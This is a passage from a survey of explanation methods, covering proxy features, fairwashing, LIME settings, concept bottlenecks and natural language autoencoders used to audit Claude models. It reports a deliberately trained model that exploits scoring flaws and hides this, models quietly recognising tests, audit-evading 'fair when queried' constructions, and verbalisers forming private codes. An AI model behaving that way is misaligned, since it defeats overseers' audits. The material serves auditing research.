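
The third line follows because E′ is the best explanation of B₊, so E cannot have a smaller error. If the final total is within ε₊, people will accept E₊ and wrongly trust the model. For example, if L(E, B) is 2 per cent, ε_R is 3 per cent and ε_A is 1 per cent, the total is 9 per cent. An explanation without the prohibited features then has a fidelity of at least 91 per cent, which is good enough for anyone who tolerates an error of 10 per cent.

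The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With two features and r = 0.95, L(E, B) and ε_A are both zero and ε_R is 10.1 per cent. The theorem guarantees a potentially misleading explanation only if people tolerate an error of 20.2 per cent, although the rule based on x₁ has an error of 10.1 per cent.

If every acceptable explanation is also an acceptable model, none can match B more closely than B₊ does. So if ε_R is greater than the tolerated error, any explanation that omits the prohibited features will fail. Auditors could estimate ε_R by training the best imitation of the model they can without using race. A poor match would be reassuring but not conclusive, because someone else might train a better imitation.

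An ordinary explanation method needs only a small change to produce misleading explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani started with a program that searches for a short set of nested if-then rules that closely matches a model's outputs. They removed every candidate rule that mentioned a prohibited feature and added a reward for including desired ones. A well-meaning developer who restricts an explanation to features that users find relevant makes much the same change.

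### Changing the inputs to tell a cause from its proxy

When x₁ and x₂ are always equal, ordinary data cannot show which one the model uses, but an intervention can. If both features equal 1, changing only x₂ to −1 changes the model's output from 1 to 0, while the explanation predicts no change. Reversing the sign of x₂ throughout the data reduces agreement between the model and the explanation from 100 per cent to zero. Shuffling the values of x₂ between cases makes the features independent and reduces agreement to 50 per cent, whatever the original correlation was.

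*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts this in terms of *identifiability*. An explanation task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the smallest error on the questions it is meant to answer. The paper's example is a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, U and V, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. On ordinary inputs, "the output depends on U", "it depends on V" and "it depends on both" all predict the output perfectly. Preferring simpler explanations rules out the true explanation, "both", and leaves a tie between U and V.

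Interventions give the right answer. If a researcher sets U to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which rules out "V alone". Doing the same to V rules out "U alone". But switching off either component by itself never changes the output, because the other still carries the input, so a researcher who relied on that test would conclude that neither mattered. In large networks, such backup routes can depend on the context, and the paper leaves open how to find the interventions that would separate them.

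A stricter test requires the explanation to match the model on every possible input, including combinations that never occur in the data. If changing x₂ alone can change the model's output, a rule based only on x₁ would fail this test because its output would stay the same. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe a method that meets this requirement when shrinking a collection of decision trees. It searches for an input on which the small and large versions disagree, corrects the small version and repeats until none remain. Some newer versions require agreement only on realistic inputs, which allows more compression. Under this weaker requirement, x₁ could replace x₂ again, since the inputs that distinguish them never occur.

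### What intervention tests can miss

LIME and Shapley values both run the model on altered inputs, but whether they can distinguish x₁ from x₂ depends on how they fill in a hidden feature. Suppose both features equal 1, so the model outputs 1, compared with an average of 0.5. If the method fills in the hidden feature with values from other rows, regardless of the visible feature, x₂ receives the whole contribution of +0.5 and x₁ receives nothing. If it uses only values that are likely given the visible feature, knowing x₁ is as good as knowing x₂, so each receives +0.25 even though the model ignores x₁.

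The problem is harder when the explanation has its own features, because the mapping determines which model features change together. Suppose switching off "lives in a poor district" changes both a postcode column and a race column. The test measures their combined effect, so it can't show which column caused it. To find out, an auditor has to change the model's own features one at a time.

Altered inputs may also be unrealistic, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the model's output for such a person may not matter in practice. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) treats a surrogate's fidelity as dependent on the region where researchers evaluate it and the altered inputs they use to fit it.

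Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, sketch a proof that any explanation method that sees only a model's inputs and outputs can give identical explanations for a fair model and an unfair one. In their proof, a dishonest developer builds a model that behaves fairly when the auditor queries it and unfairly otherwise, as earlier researchers had done in practice. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness".

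This construction requires a model that can distinguish the auditor's queries from ordinary cases. That is easy if the queries are strange combinations of values, but harder if the auditor takes real cases and changes one plausible detail. The result means that such a test cannot guarantee that a model is fair, but it can still provide good evidence that a model is unfair. Changing only the race column shows whether the model uses that column, but not whether race affects the decision through proxies such as postcode and occupation, which the test leaves unchanged.

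### Correct explanations that change after retraining

A correct explanation of one model may be wrong about its replacement. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete at once. If two features carry the same information, some equally good models will rely more on one and some more on the other. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, and if it is also stable, it has to put the same one first every time, so it will be wrong about some of the models. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

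Their example is a credit model that uses both annual income and the ratio of debt to income. If the model is retrained 20 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, SHAP might rank income first in about half the runs. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They recommend averaging each feature's contribution over at least 25 models and reporting a tie when neither feature is clearly ahead.

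A broader explanation feature could have a similar effect. "Income and debts" would probably describe all 20 credit models correctly, although it wouldn't show which column each one relied on. Losing that detail is an advantage here, because the detail was partly an accident of training.

### Hiding a feature in a broad category

The same loss of detail can hide the effect of an important feature. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a higher risk of reoffending for black defendants. A developer could put race into a broad category called "socioeconomic factors", which would hide its effect.

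Suppose that for one defendant, race contributes +0.30 to the predicted risk, income −0.25 and education −0.03. The explanation adds these up and shows "socioeconomic factors: +0.02". The sum is correct and, unlike the earlier examples, this one needs no proxy. But most people would conclude that the category hardly mattered, even though race alone raised the predicted risk by 30 percentage points.

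Nobody can recover the individual contributions from the total. A model that ignored race and gave income and education a combined +0.02 would produce the same bar. However, the contributions will not cancel for every defendant. If income contributed +0.05 for another defendant and the rest stayed the same, the category's total would be +0.32. Someone who compared many explanations would see that the category mattered, but still could not tell that race was the reason.

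One remedy is to show the size of the contributions before they cancel. Their absolute values add up to 0.58, and people who saw that figure beside +0.02 would have a reason to look inside the category. This would not help if the developer had merged values within a single column. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that putting White and Asian people, or White and Black people, into one category could reduce the measured importance of race to nearly zero.

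### How far the theorems go

These results show that misleading explanations can exist, not that they are common. One invented example is enough to prove Theorem 3.1, and Theorem 3.2 applies only when its condition holds. If a surrogate can use both the true feature and an imperfect proxy, the true feature fits better, so a method that maximises fidelity tends to choose the true feature. It is most likely to choose the proxy when the true feature is missing from the explanation features, either because the developer removed it or because nobody had a readable name for it.

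The risk is greater when the developer has something to hide. Many surrogates can have similar fidelity while differing in how fair they make the model look, so a developer can search for one that has high fidelity and makes the model look fair, a practice called fairwashing. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* reports that no detection method can completely eliminate fairwashing in general. A theorem can't establish how often fairwashing happens, because that depends on developers and their incentives.

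Proxy explanations can still be useful despite these results. At r = 0.95, someone who knows only x₁ can predict the model's output 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. That could be enough for a bank that wants to estimate how many applications its model will refuse next month. But the accuracy depends on the correlation, and would fall to 67 per cent if r fell to 0.5.

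A refused applicant who wants to know what to change and an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses race both need an explanation that remains correct under intervention. If the available tests can't distinguish between the candidate explanations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all those that fit. For the two-feature model, ordinary data alone would justify reporting only that it uses x₁, x₂ or some combination of them.

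## Computer tests that vary the chosen features and concepts

The theorems do not show how much an ordinary explanation depends on the features a developer chooses. Researchers can test this by keeping the model and input the same, changing only the explanation features and comparing the results. The earlier tests below used image classifiers that are now several generations old, so their numbers are only of historical interest. But anyone who uses LIME still has to choose regions, replacement colours and bins.

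### Regions and replacement colours

In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) trained a network that detected malaria in photographs of blood cells with 96 per cent accuracy. They ran LIME with four programs that divide a picture into regions. For 85 infected cells that the network had classified correctly, they compared LIME's top region with an area marked by hand as the sign of infection. They measured overlap by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

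| Program that finds the regions | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Quick-Shift, as LIME uses it by default | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quick-Shift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 |

The network and the pictures were the same, so the differences come entirely from the regions. However, a high overlap only means that the explanation matches a person's judgement of where the parasite is. If the network had relied on a stain at the edge of the cell, an explanation that correctly identified the stain would have scored badly. Schallner and colleagues also tuned the programs to maximise this overlap, so the table partly shows how far a developer can move an explanation towards the answer people expect.

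In *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, Sokol and Flach (2024) tested whether hiding a region of an image removes the information in it. They divided photographs into 5 to 40 regions and hid more and more of them, using 100 random patterns at each step and 11 ways of choosing the replacement colour. Each time, they recorded how much the probability of the original top label changed. The classifier was Inception v3, a later version of the network in the guitar example.

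Filling each region with its own average colour, as LIME does, changed the probability less than any other choice, which means the network could still recognise much of the picture. The gap widened as the regions got smaller, because a small patch of a photograph is often nearly one colour already. The other ten choices barely differed from one another on average.

The choice of colour can still matter a lot for a single picture. In a later version of the Eskimo dog test, black again hid far more than average colours did. Giving each region a different random colour had an intermediate effect, lowering the probability only from 84 to 56 per cent, because the edges between the colours still traced the dog's outline. White worked about as well as black over the whole experiment, but Sokol and Flach warn that it may hide little in this photograph because the background is snow.

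LIME's best-known example also involves snow. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, and LIME's explanation highlighted the snow. Sokol and Flach question how reliable such explanations are, because LIME replaces a patch with its average colour, which for a snowy patch is an off-white that still looks like snow. If the classifier hardly reacts to the replacement, LIME gives the snow too small a weight, and a developer checking whether a new classifier relies on snow could miss that it does.

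### Bins for tables

A bin's edges can determine whether a feature appears to count for or against a decision. Suppose a model approves applicants aged 30 to 40 and those over 60, including a 38-year-old woman. To explain her approval, LIME generates altered copies of her data with ages spread evenly from 20 to 80. If her age bin is the only explanation feature, its weight is the approval rate inside the bin minus the rate outside.

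With a bin from 30 to 40, the rates are 100 per cent inside and 40 per cent outside, so the weight is +0.6. With a bin from 35 to 60, the rates are 20 per cent inside and 71 per cent outside, so the weight is about −0.5. The model and the applicant are the same, but her age helps her in one explanation and hurts her in the other.

Sokol and Flach derived the general formula for a linear surrogate on bins. The surrogate's weights depend only on the model's average output in certain groups of bins and the number of data points in each group. Someone can therefore change the explanation without changing the model, by moving the bin edges or adding data points. In an earlier version of the article, Sokol and Flach (2020) called such explanations "fragile, possibly misleading" and easy to manipulate.

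They also compared their recommended decision-tree bins with quartiles, LIME's usual four groups of equal size. Together, the bins for all the columns divide the data into boxes, and a good set of boxes has similar outcomes within each box. On Boston house-price data, the tree did better with 80 boxes than quartiles did with 441. On diabetes data, it did better with 224 boxes than quartiles did with 428.

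Sokol and Flach used the real outcomes in this test instead of a model's predictions, and argue that this does not affect the comparison. The test shows that a tree follows a pattern with fewer boxes. But bin edges chosen to follow the pattern may mean little to a reader, so they also want developers to check that each bin makes sense to the people who will use it.

### Concepts as explanation features

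Regions and bins are pieces of the input. A concept such as "striped" is more abstract, since stripes can appear anywhere in a picture and look different from one animal to another. Developers look for concepts in the network's activations rather than in the pixels.

To find the concept "striped", a developer collects pictures with and without stripes, records the activations each picture produces at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. This gives a *concept vector*, v, a direction in the space of activations. The score of a new picture with activations a is v · a, the sum of each activation multiplied by the matching number in v. A higher score should mean the picture is more likely to contain stripes.

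The developer repeats this for other concepts, then trains a second classifier to predict the picture's class from the concept scores. The result is a *post-hoc concept bottleneck*. The original network is unchanged up to the chosen layer, but the final decision uses only the named scores. A prediction of a bird species might come with high scores for "yellow belly" and "black crown".

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that accuracy in predicting the class, which developers often use to judge these bottlenecks, is a poor test. They replaced the concept vectors with meaningless random ones. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors and approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Bottlenecks with real concepts were only slightly more accurate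 than those with the same number of random vectors.

A small example shows why. Suppose a picture's activations are just two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and two random vectors produce the scores s₁ = a₁ + 2a₂ and s₂ = 3a₁ − a₂. Then:

a₁ = (s₁ + 2s₂)/7

a₂ = (3s₁ − s₂)/7

The second classifier can recover the activations exactly and make the same decision as the original network. A developer could name the scores "striped" and "red" without making the classifier less accurate. Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but if they vary in only m independent directions, m random scores are generally enough to recover them.

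### Labels that teach the wrong concept

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a bottleneck faithful if its scores match the concepts present in the pictures. This differs from faithfulness to the original network, because a correct "striped" score does not show that the network relied on stripes. But if the scores are wrong, the explanation describes the picture incorrectly, regardless of what the network used.

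Few collections of pictures come with labels for every concept, so developers have two common substitutes. They can learn the concept from a different collection that has labels, or they can ask a vision-language model, which relates pictures to text, to label the pictures they have. The second approach works despite mistakes if this condition holds:

average of (c̃(x) − c*(x)) · f(x) = 0

Here c̃(x) is the label that the vision-language model gave picture x (1 if it detected the concept and 0 if not), c*(x) is the true label, and f(x) denotes the activations. The condition must hold for every concept and every activation. It holds if all the labels are right, but also if the mistakes are not systematically related to the activations.

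Suppose one activation is 1 for pictures of water and 0 for all others. If the labels wrongly include "boat" for many pictures of empty water, the average is positive, and the bottleneck learns to treat water as evidence of a boat. If the labels also wrongly omit "boat" from just as many pictures of water, the mistakes cancel and the average is zero.

To test this, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial pictures of a single object with a known shape, colour and texture. There were 36 classes, so guessing would be right about 3 per cent of the time. They gave the concept scores to two final classifiers. One learned from data how to use the scores, and the other applied the correct rule, such as assigning a red, striped square to the class for red, striped squares. If the scores measure the concepts they are named after, the correct rule should classify the pictures accurately.

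| How the bottleneck learned its concepts | Concepts identified correctly | Accuracy, learned classifier | Accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, pictures from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

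The learned classifier was almost perfect in every case because it could use the scores whatever they meant. Random errors in the labels did little harm. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the average label is still 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent, so the two cases remain easy to tell apart.

Grounding DINO got 85 per cent of the concepts right, but the correct rule almost always failed. The concept score is probably high because most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a program that rarely detects anything is usually right. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO had trouble detecting these concepts, and they blame the difference between the natural photographs it was built for and plain shapes on a white background. It might do better on photographs.

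One proposed warning sign applies to concepts learned from a different collection of pictures. A developer can train a classifier to tell the two collections' activations apart. The more easily it does so, the worse the concept scores are likely to be. The classifier's success had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors, and the test needs no concept labels for the new pictures.

For labels from a vision-language model, they measure how strongly the mistakes correlate with the activations. This correlation looks less useful for choosing between programs. Grounding DINO had the lowest average (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so it would rank first even though its bottleneck did worst under the correct rule. The size of the errors also matters, and developers usually lack the true labels needed to measure both.

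### What deletion and insertion scores measure

Some recent methods are meant to find concepts that are both readable and faithful. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) introduced FACE, which needs no concept labels. It takes a network's activations for many pictures of one class and looks for 25 patterns that, added together in different amounts, approximately reproduce those activations. Two earlier methods, ICE and CRAFT, did only this. When Bhusal and colleagues gave a network CRAFT's reconstructions of pictures of trains, it recognised only 40 per cent of them, although it had classified all the originals correctly.

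FACE adds a penalty for changing the network's predictions. It minimises:

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ))

A holds the original activations, W holds the patterns, U holds the amount of each pattern in each picture, and h is the last part of the network, which turns activations into a prediction. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. λ sets the weight of this second term.

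Bhusal and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence limits how much the predictions change, but the limit can be loose in practice. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average divergence for one network was 0.22. Their formula then allows an average total change of √(2 × 0.22) = 0.66, enough to move up to a third of the probability from some labels to others. The proof also concerns only fidelity, so it does not establish that anyone will interpret the patterns correctly.

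Two tests measure faithfulness. The deletion test removes the concepts from the activations, starting with the most important, and records how quickly the network loses accuracy. Its score is the area above the accuracy curve, so a higher score is better. The insertion test adds the concepts back to blank activations and measures how quickly accuracy recovers. For the same network on ImageNet, FACE scored 0.89 on deletion, compared with 0.75 for CRAFT and 0.48 for ICE. On insertion, FACE scored 0.97, CRAFT 0.93 and ICE 0.91.

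These scores are good evidence that the network's prediction depends on the patterns, but they do not test what the patterns mean. FACE shows the reader patches of pictures in which a pattern is strong, and the reader has to work out what the patches have in common. For the class "grey hair", CRAFT's top patches showed hair, while FACE's showed faces. A reader might take the faces to represent wrinkles, skin colour or face shape, and the deletion score would be the same in each case. Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the concepts on people.

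*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts with the concept names instead. A language model generates visible attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation program finds them in the pictures. Each attribute's concept vector is the average activation for regions with that attribute minus the average for regions with other attributes. ConEx then combines a map of where the concept appears with a map of which areas mattered to the prediction.

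ConEx computes its deletion and insertion scores by hiding or revealing parts of the picture, whereas FACE changes the activations directly. ConEx has one pair of scores for removing or adding individual pixels in ranked order and another for doing the same with whole concepts. Each score is the area under the curve, so a lower deletion score is better, whereas in FACE a higher one is better. For one network on ImageNet, ConEx scored 51.2 on concept insertion, against 48.2 for the best rival, and 8.7 on concept deletion, against 9.6. These leads are modest, and hiding part of a photograph creates an unnatural picture, as it does in LIME.

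Elisha and colleagues therefore added a test on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts, such as beaks, wings and tails, can be changed one at a time to measure how much each matters to the classifier. ConEx scored 0.64 for highlighting only the parts that mattered, and the next-best method scored 0.61. In a study, 58 people saw a highlighted concept and chose the matching explanation from five options. They were right 72 per cent of the time with ConEx and 58 per cent with ACE, an older method. This shows that people could tell the concepts apart, which is a limited kind of understanding.

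The way ConEx selects concepts creates another risk. It keeps a class's attributes only if they appear often enough and together cover enough of the object. Elisha and colleagues consider it a strength that the resulting explanations leave out accidental background features. But if a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, an explanation based on ears and fur leaves out what the reader needs to know. A poor deletion score might reveal the problem, but only to someone who checked the score for that classifier.

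### A random network as a control

A concept can also look convincing in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain areas that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper argues that researchers should run a similar check on explanation methods by applying them to a network with random weights.

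The test has four steps. Choose a score for the explanation, such as how accurately a linear classifier finds a concept in the activations. Calculate it for the trained network, then for B copies of the network with different random weights. Finally, count how many random networks score at least as well and calculate:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well)/(B + 1)

A small p means the trained network's score would be unusual for a random network. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the test need not take much compute.

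The paper reports this test on BERT, a language model from 2018. A linear classifier tried to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations at each layer, much as a concept vector would. It did far better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did it do significantly better than it did on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Even random weights turn different words into different activations, so a classifier can learn which activations go with praise. The random concept vectors worked for a similar reason, since mixing information at random does not destroy it.

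For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is available from the words themselves before the network processes them. The comparison with random networks shows whether training added something that the method can detect.

The paper calls this a low bar, and a method that clears it may still be wrong. A trained network can contain information about a concept without using it, so convincing evidence for a concept vector also requires an intervention to test whether the network uses the concept. Other controls can test narrower points. For example, shuffling the concept labels tests whether the classifier would find a pattern in meaningless labels.

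### Fidelity for different groups

An average fidelity score can also hide less faithful explanations for some groups. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured fidelity separately by sex or racial group in four datasets about income, law students, intensive care and reoffending. Overall fidelity was above 85 per cent. But when LIME explained a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam, fidelity for the worst-off racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. For reoffending, the largest shortfall was 0.9 points.

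The larger group sometimes got the worse explanations. On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes and was 6.9 points below average for the worse-off sex. With two groups, that shortfall equals the gap multiplied by the better-off sex's share of the data. That share was therefore about a third, so the worse-off sex was the majority.

SHAP had no gaps when it used all the model's features, because its contributions then add up exactly to the prediction. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanation to fewer features, as developers often do to make it easier to read. On the intensive-care data, LIME's gaps were also larger with fewer features. Simplifying an explanation can therefore make it match the model less closely, mainly for one group.

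These errors can also make a model look fairer than it is. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the gap between two groups' approval rates under the surrogate differs from the model's gap by exactly the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups. Suppose a model approves 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. If the surrogate gets the men's rate right but overestimates the women's by 10 points, the gap appears to be 10 points instead of 20.

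Balagopalan and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps by giving more weight to the cases that a first surrogate got wrong. This reduced the gaps for LIME on three of the four datasets when it explained a neural network, but did not remove them. Giving a decision-tree surrogate equal numbers of examples from each group mostly did not help. In one test, restricting both the model and the surrogate to features that revealed little about a patient's sex brought the gaps in accuracy close to zero. They recommend telling users about any gaps that remain.

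Equal fidelity would not guarantee that every group benefits equally. Popoola and Sheppard argue that even equal attributions across groups are not enough for "epistemic fairness", by which they mean that all groups can understand explanations and act on them equally well. Computer tests can count a surrogate's errors for each group, but finding out what people come to believe about the model requires an experiment with people.

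## Experiments on describing language models in plain words

Concept methods score each name on a list. For language models, researchers now also use verbalisers, which write whole sentences about a model's activations.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer passes the next an activation, which is usually a list of thousands of numbers. Although the model's inputs and outputs are words, its layers take in these numbers, so a sentence such as "the next line will end in 'rabbit'" explains the model in features it does not compute with.

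The verbaliser maps activations to sentences. LIME's mappings are simple rules that anyone can check, such as deleting a word or painting over a region, whereas a verbaliser is a large neural network that learned many facts in its own training. Its sentences may therefore be fluent and correct but depend little on the activation.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Nobody has a dataset of activations paired with correct descriptions to train a verbaliser on. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) do without one by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Chalnev reached the same idea independently and, in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, compares it to translating a text into another language and back, which should roughly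 recover the original.

The method has five steps.

1. Run some text through the target model, the one to explain, and record the activation h for one token at a middle-to-late layer.
2. Give h to the verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and h takes the place of one token in that prompt. The verbaliser writes a short text, z.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, a copy of the target model without its later layers. It produces an estimate of the activation, ĥ, from the text alone.
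4. Calculate the error, ‖h − ĥ‖², by squaring the difference between each pair of numbers and adding up the results.
5. Update both networks. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

Minimising the reconstruction error does not require readable English, and in early runs the text sometimes became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a "warm start". Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text, without seeing the activations, and guesses what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Both networks train on these guesses first, so the verbaliser starts by learning to imitate an outside reader. The researchers acknowledge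 that this introduces "unknown biases".

They measure success by the fraction of variance the reconstruction recovers:

fraction recovered = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²)/(average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

### Audits of Claude

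One test used a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it". Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit". To check whether the description had captured something the model uses, the team edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. With a large enough addition, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The change worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd.

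Putting "mouse" in the description might have just made the model more likely to output that word. A second test avoids this problem. The prompt asked for a random odd number, but the system instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd numbers than a random change to the activation did. However, the even answers depended on small details of the set-up, and the team could not reproduce them through Anthropic's public interface.

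The descriptions have also helped uncover faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model used it, which made the team suspect the training data. The team then found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer.

For a more systematic test, the team used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that the scoring system favoured this. An AI agent had to find the common cause of dozens of such habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, reports that the agent succeeded in 12 to 15 per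 cent of attempts when it could use the autoencoder but not the training data, and in less than 3 per cent without the autoencoder.

That is a real improvement, although most attempts still failed. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention the scoring system. When the agent could search the documents used to train the model on the flaws, searching alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained the secret. That may not matter to an auditor, but it means that a description that mentions the secret does not prove the target model was using it at that token.

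Anthropic also uses the method to look for signs that a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. Such signs appeared 16 per cent of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding, on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1 per cent of real conversations. As expected, the rate fell when the team made test prompts more realistic and rose when they shifted the model's activations in a direction associated with being tested.

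These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they do not measure how often the model recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test, so a different sample size would give a different rate. In a blackmail scenario, the method found signs of test awareness less often than the model's output expressed it openly.

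### False claims in the descriptions

The descriptions contain false claims about the input "at a substantial rate", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. Broad themes are more reliable than details. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records included a specific chronicle that was not in the passage. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true.

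The reconstructor offers only a weak check on single claims. On average, deleting true claims from a description increased the error more than deleting false ones did, but this varied a lot between texts. All these checks also cover only claims about the input, which a reader can compare with the text, unlike claims about the model's reasoning.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that reconstruction is the wrong test of a description. Reconstructing an activation from a sentence shows that the sentence contains enough information to identify the activation, but the sentence can still be wrong about what the activation does. In the same way, "the neighbour with the poodle" can direct a visitor to the right house even if the dog is a terrier.

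In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how much reconstruction depends on the details of a description, using a publicly available autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction. Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives. Only 2.1 per cent of these changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. That figure is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time.

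Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but removing the content words ruined it. The reconstruction score therefore depended mainly on the general topic. Most of the details were not in the activation, so the verbaliser had little basis for them.

Dingeto also found a worse problem in small artificial examples where the true content of every activation was known. Because the verbaliser and reconstructor train together, they can develop a private code. For example, the verbaliser might write "red" whenever an object is blue, and the reconstructor would still recover the right activation from the false sentence. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the score fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims still affected it.

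Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But a paraphrase of "the mirror is red" still mentions the colour red, so a code like Dingeto's could still work after paraphrasing, which makes a separately trained reconstructor a better test.

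### Attempts at repair

One way to make the descriptions more accurate is to reward true statements directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds, then for 50 more with a reward based on another language model's check of the claims against the text. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The reward covers only claims about the text, so it may not make claims about the model's reasoning any more accurate.

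Bazzani and Mossing (who also worked on the original method) gave the verbaliser activations from many layers instead of one, plus a summary of activations at earlier tokens, which improved the results on most of their tests. Every score rose over the first 100 rounds of training, but after that the descriptions became worse at revealing the period of a book or a plausible technique for a maths problem, even though the reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help the reconstructor may displace details useful to an auditor.

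Dingeto instead changes the target model. It adds a penalty to the model's training loss when simple linear classifiers fail to read selected facts from its activations. In the artificial examples, new verbalisers then described the selected facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a real but tiny language model, verbalisers got only 44 to 46 per cent of the selected content right, though the control was close to zero.

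The model's prediction loss rose more when more content had to stay readable. With 64 selected words, it rose by 0.010 nats (the usual unit for this loss), which is within the margin of error. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. Only what developers select in advance stays readable, so the method would not reveal a motive nobody had anticipated.

### Reading the activation or the text

A description can be true of the input and still reveal nothing about the model. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information *privileged* if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested two methods that predate natural language autoencoders. Patchscopes inserts a single activation, along with a prompt, into a language model that has had no special training.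 LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning) trains the verbaliser to answer questions about the activations of all input tokens.

The tests ask for facts, such as the currency of a country named in the input. The verbaliser receives the target model's activations and the question. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave the same language model only the input text and the question. These are the shares of correct answers for Llama 3, averaged over 15 layers for the two verbalisers:

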